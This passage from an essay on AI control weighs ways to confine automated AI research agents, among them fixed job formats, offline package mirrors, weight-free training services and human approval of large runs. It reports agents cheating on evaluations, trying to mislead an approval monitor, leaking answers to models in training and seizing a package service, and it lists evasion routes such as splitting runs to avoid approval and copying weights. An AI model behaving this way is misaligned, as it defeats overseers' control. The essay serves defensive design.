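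However, a perfectly safe oracle helps little if somebody else builds a dangerous agent. The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect somebody will. Agents are faster, because people slow down any process they take part in. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Agents should also become more capable, since they can choose which data to collect and what to try next. A company that kept to oracles would fall behind in both speed and capability.

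Byrnes's answer depends on a rule that everyone has to follow. Without such a rule, a careful company needs designs that slow it down much less than a pure oracle does.

### People and fixed formats

The design closest to an oracle has people carry out the experiments that the AI proposes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much work that takes. They gave 43 researchers one project idea each, without saying whether it came from an AI or a human expert. The 24 who received AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours each. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to about $2,500 per idea, before computing costs.

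People who write the code for an experiment understand it, so this design can meet all three conditions of confinement, and it permits any research that people can do. Its weakness is that people have to spend 94 hours on each idea, and reading the ideas was a poor guide to which were good. Before anyone tried them, expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas at 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas at 4.6. After the experiments, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The final gap could be due to chance, but the larger drop for the AI ideas was statistically significant. The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models probably have better ones, but a company would still need to know which are good.

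A second AI can do this work much faster, provided the first may only submit requests in a fixed form. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models described ideas in plain language. A coding model turned each idea into changes to a standard program, a scheduler found free chips, and a worker machine ran the program and sent back scores and logs. In ten rounds, the system found a training method that raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On a second task, the system cut a training run from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

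The AI that proposes ideas is confined to text here, but no person reads the text before the coding model acts on it, though the ideas are short enough that a person could. Splitting the work may reduce quality somewhat. On the maths task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when it coded them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded them, though GPT-5 was also the weaker coder in these tests. The format also did not prevent cheating. During development, models several times proposed changes that gave the model in training access to the words it was supposed to predict.

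In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed a looser format but checked submissions more strictly. Their agents could write any training program, but first had to describe the method in a short paper without results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Any edit to the code required new approval. Once approved, the program could run for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model.

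Agents can't rewrite the description after seeing the results, which deals with one of the faults in ResearchArena's papers. The agents worked on ten model failures, such as sycophancy and deception, and tried between 44 and 221 methods on each. In every case, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals.

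A format can also be too strict. Wen and colleagues' agents performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, so a company would do better to restrict what a job can access than to dictate the agent's steps.

### Packages and data from an offline copy

Experiments also need software, papers and data. A company can download what it expects its agents to need, scan it, and place a copy inside each sandbox. Agents can then install packages without sending requests to an outside server. The copy should also be read-only, so that agents can't leave messages for each other in it, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. This design closes one route out of the sandbox, but the agents' code still runs without anyone reading it.

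Removing internet access seems to do little harm to the research. Chen and colleagues reran their system on sycophancy, removing one part each time, and detected no loss without internet access. Without a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled at the start, the best method achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. Without the forum where agents shared results, it achieved 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons, about the size of the forum's apparent effect. Still, agents plausibly need to know what others have tried, and they can learn that offline from a survey compiled in advance. The forum is harder to replace safely because it is shared storage.

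The design fails when an agent needs something outside the copy, such as a database. The agent then has to ask a person to add it, which may happen often in a new field. The copy also goes out of date, so known security flaws stay in it until someone updates it.

### Training without the weights

An agent that trains a capable model can usually copy it too. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune (further train) existing models at leading AI companies run their programs on machines that can read the model's weights. A person or agent with that access could save a copy of the model, move it elsewhere, or run it without anyone logging the output.

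Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines launched in 2025, keeps the weights out of reach. The model stays on the company's servers, and the researcher's program sends it a few basic requests:

1. Create a small set of extra numbers, known as a LoRA, to train alongside the fixed original model.
2. Run the model on these examples, score the output with this formula, and work out how each extra number should change.
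3. Apply those changes.
4. Generate text with the trained model.

Older services accepted a customer's data but applied their own training method. A researcher can use Tinker's requests to build most of the common methods or invent new ones. Before Tinker launched, a Princeton group used it to train theorem provers, and a Berkeley group ran its own reinforcement learning system on it.

Redwood Research thinks such a service could support most work on reinforcement learning, new training tasks, and how training affects a model's personality. Work on the first stage of training, or on making programs run faster, needs closer access, but researchers can usually do it on small models or early versions of large ones. The main exception is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Redwood finds it plausible that most research at AI companies, perhaps the vast majority, could proceed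 without direct access to the weights of powerful models. This is an informed guess. Redwood had received early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports.

Using LoRA may reduce quality somewhat. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), models trained with LoRA often produce worse output than models fine-tuned in the usual way, although Thinking Machines says its version can match the usual method. A company could offer full training through the same kind of service, but it would lose the savings from running many users' jobs together.

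This design prevents the most worrying kind of persistence, in which a copy of a powerful model runs somewhere without permission. Tinker lets customers download their LoRA, which does nothing without the original model but can still carry information, so a company's internal version should keep it on the server. Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. An agent might train a model to misbehave in ways the service's monitors don't notice, and Redwood says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent this. Agents might also attack the servers. Redwood thinks the servers would be much easier to defend than weights that every researcher can read, but OpenAI's agents did gain control of the company's package service.

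### Returning only some of the results

A company can also limit what the agent receives from each run. An agent that receives only a few numbers can't search the logs for credentials or test answers, and it can't use a log to leave notes for a later session. However, this restriction doesn't require a person to review the agent's next job before it runs, and it can make the research much worse.

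In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve the program that decides what a language model stores and sees while it sorts texts into categories. When the agent saw only the code and scores of earlier attempts, its programs reached a median accuracy of 34.6%. AI-written summaries raised this only to 34.9%, while full records of what had happened in each attempt raised it to 50.0%. *EMHO* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a navigation task, with a score of 63.3 without the history of earlier attempts and 76.7 with it. Both papers promote systems that use full records, which could bias the comparisons, but the 15-point gap in *Meta-Harness* is hard to dismiss.

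One compromise keeps most of the useful detail. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes instructions for another model and sees everything that happens on practice examples. On a separate set of examples, it sees only the overall accuracy, so that it can't fit its instructions to them. The system beat a leading method on all four tasks of this kind. Li and colleagues didn't test it with more detail on the separate examples, so the result doesn't show that withholding that detail didn't hurt performance.

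Wen and colleagues found that repeated scores can leak answers, so a company also needs a final test that the agent can't query at all. One session can still leave notes for the next in the logs from practice data, and a company that returns those logs has to accept this or monitor them.

### Answers that a program can check

For formal proofs, a company can keep every log and failed attempt inside the sandbox and let out only the proof. It can do the same with the answers to some optimization problems. Li and colleagues' agents tried to pack circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. With 32 circles they reached 2.940, just above the best human result of 2.939. The answer consists of 96 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle, and a short program can confirm that no circles overlap. At ten digits per number, the answer carries at most about 3,200 bits.

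The agents ran a lot of code to find that answer, but none of the code has to leave a closed sandbox. All three conditions can hold again at the sandbox's boundary. However, this limits the AI to questions whose answers a short program can check, which excludes most of what an AI company wants to know.

### Approving only the large run

An agent might try 200 methods in half-hour runs on one chip, roughly as in Chen and colleagues' study, and then test the best one in a five-day run on 1,000 chips. A company could require human approval for every run or only for the large one.

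Assume that a reviewer needs 52.5 minutes for a small run, the average time that reviewers in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study spent on a project's paper and code, and a full working day for the large run. If the small runs happen one after another and reviewers are available day and night, the two designs compare as follows:

| | People approve every run | People approve only the large run |
|---|---|---|
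| Human handling | 183 hours | 8 hours |
| Total time | 403 hours, or 17 days | 228 hours, or 9.5 days |
| Share of runs that a person approves | 100% | 0.5% |
| Share of computing that a person approves | 100% | 99.9% |

If no runs needed approval, the project would take 220 hours, so checking the large run adds less than 4%. Checking the small runs as well nearly doubles the total. If reviewers spent only fifteen minutes on each small run, handling time would fall to 58 hours, but they would probably understand less of what they approved.

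The last two rows of the table show what the design with less review protects against. Approving the one large run covers nearly all of the danger from the model it produces or from a huge waste of computing. But 200 other programs run unread, and any of them could attack something. Claude's harmful package took very little computing, so the small runs also need the closed sandbox and the offline copy. The rule should require approval for large runs and for anything people can't undo, including publishing anything, deleting other people's files and changing shared code, however small the job.

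An agent could also split a large run into small ones. If approval starts at 100 chip-hours, 1,200 runs just below that limit use about as much computing as the large run in the example. A cap on the project's total computing prevents this. So does barring small runs from loading a model that an earlier run saved, because training then can't continue across runs.

The person who approves the large run sees a method that scored best out of 200, and part of that score is probably luck. Repeating the small run a few times with fresh random numbers would take half an hour each time and show how much of the score is luck. It would also make sense to read some of the unapproved runs afterwards. At the 2.4% rate of cheating in Chen and colleagues' study, about five of the 200 would involve cheating. A random sample of 20 would take 17.5 hours to read and have about a 40% chance of including at least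 one of them.

This design suits projects with many small experiments and few large ones. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so researchers might need many long runs to see them. Reviewing 50 large runs at one eight-hour day each would take 400 hours of reviewers' time, though waiting for the reviews would add little to the project's total time.

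### Required and convenient access

AI research strictly requires only that somebody run the experiments and report the results, so all direct access is a convenience. But it saves 94 hours per idea, which is hard to give up. It is more practical to ask whether a narrower substitute keeps most of the speed and quality.

| Access | Narrower substitute | What still needs full access | Evidence on the substitute's cost |
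|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Jobs in a fixed format | Repairing live systems | Works on small models; no direct comparison with free access |
| Internet | A read-only offline copy | Work that depends on new outside material | No detectable loss in one run |
| Model weights | A training service | Interpretability of the most capable models | Expert guesses only |
| Full logs | Full detail on practice data, overall scores on test data | Finding out why a test result is poor | Large losses when agents see only scores; none measured for this mixture |
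| Credentials for other people's jobs | An engineer who applies the AI's fixes | Urgent repairs | For one repair, roughly twelve hours instead of two |

Seeing the results of its runs is close to a requirement for an AI researcher. With the same number of ideas, Si, Yang and colleagues' system did clearly better when the model could see how its earlier ideas had performed. Live internet access seems to be only a convenience for at least some research, which is fortunate because it is among the hardest kinds of access to undo when something goes wrong. Whether the AI needs model weights depends on the project.

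There is little evidence on how much quality a company would lose by adopting several limits at once. The tests mostly used small models and changed one thing at a time. The losses may multiply. If they do, four limits that each preserve 90% of the quality would together preserve about 66%.

### Whether erosion is inevitable

Gwern argues that agents will always win over oracles, which only answer questions. An agent can choose only to answer, so it can do anything an oracle can, and more when actions help. People who stay involved eventually contribute little. In chess between human-computer teams, for example, victories increasingly came from human mistakes by about 2007.

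This argument is convincing about ability, but it is weaker evidence of what companies will choose, since a company that buys an agent can't be sure the agent will refrain from acting when it should. Gwern also acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always remain.

A company that wants its AI to run many short experiments probably can't keep it strictly confined to text under that pressure. But once the AI can run them, the case for giving it more access gets weaker. Many of the actions that Gwern credits with making an AI more capable, such as choosing which data to train on and how long to compute, take place inside a training run and need neither an internet connection nor credentials for anyone else's jobs.

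Some limits also save people work, and a company doesn't need much discipline to keep a restriction that its staff prefer. Redwood Research reports that researchers were thrilled to run models on a central server instead of hosting the models themselves, even though this gave them less control. Thinking Machines sells Tinker partly on the basis that customers don't have to manage a cluster.

That preference could change. A training service sends requests over a network, which may waste computing power, and Redwood expects automated researchers to put more effort into saving it. Direct access to the weights would then become more tempting. Some projects will need an exemption anyway. Redwood thinks a service would be a big improvement even if a tenth of researchers kept direct access, because the company could watch those few more closely. If the share of researchers with exemptions rose year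 after year, the limit would be eroding, and the company could see this in its own records.
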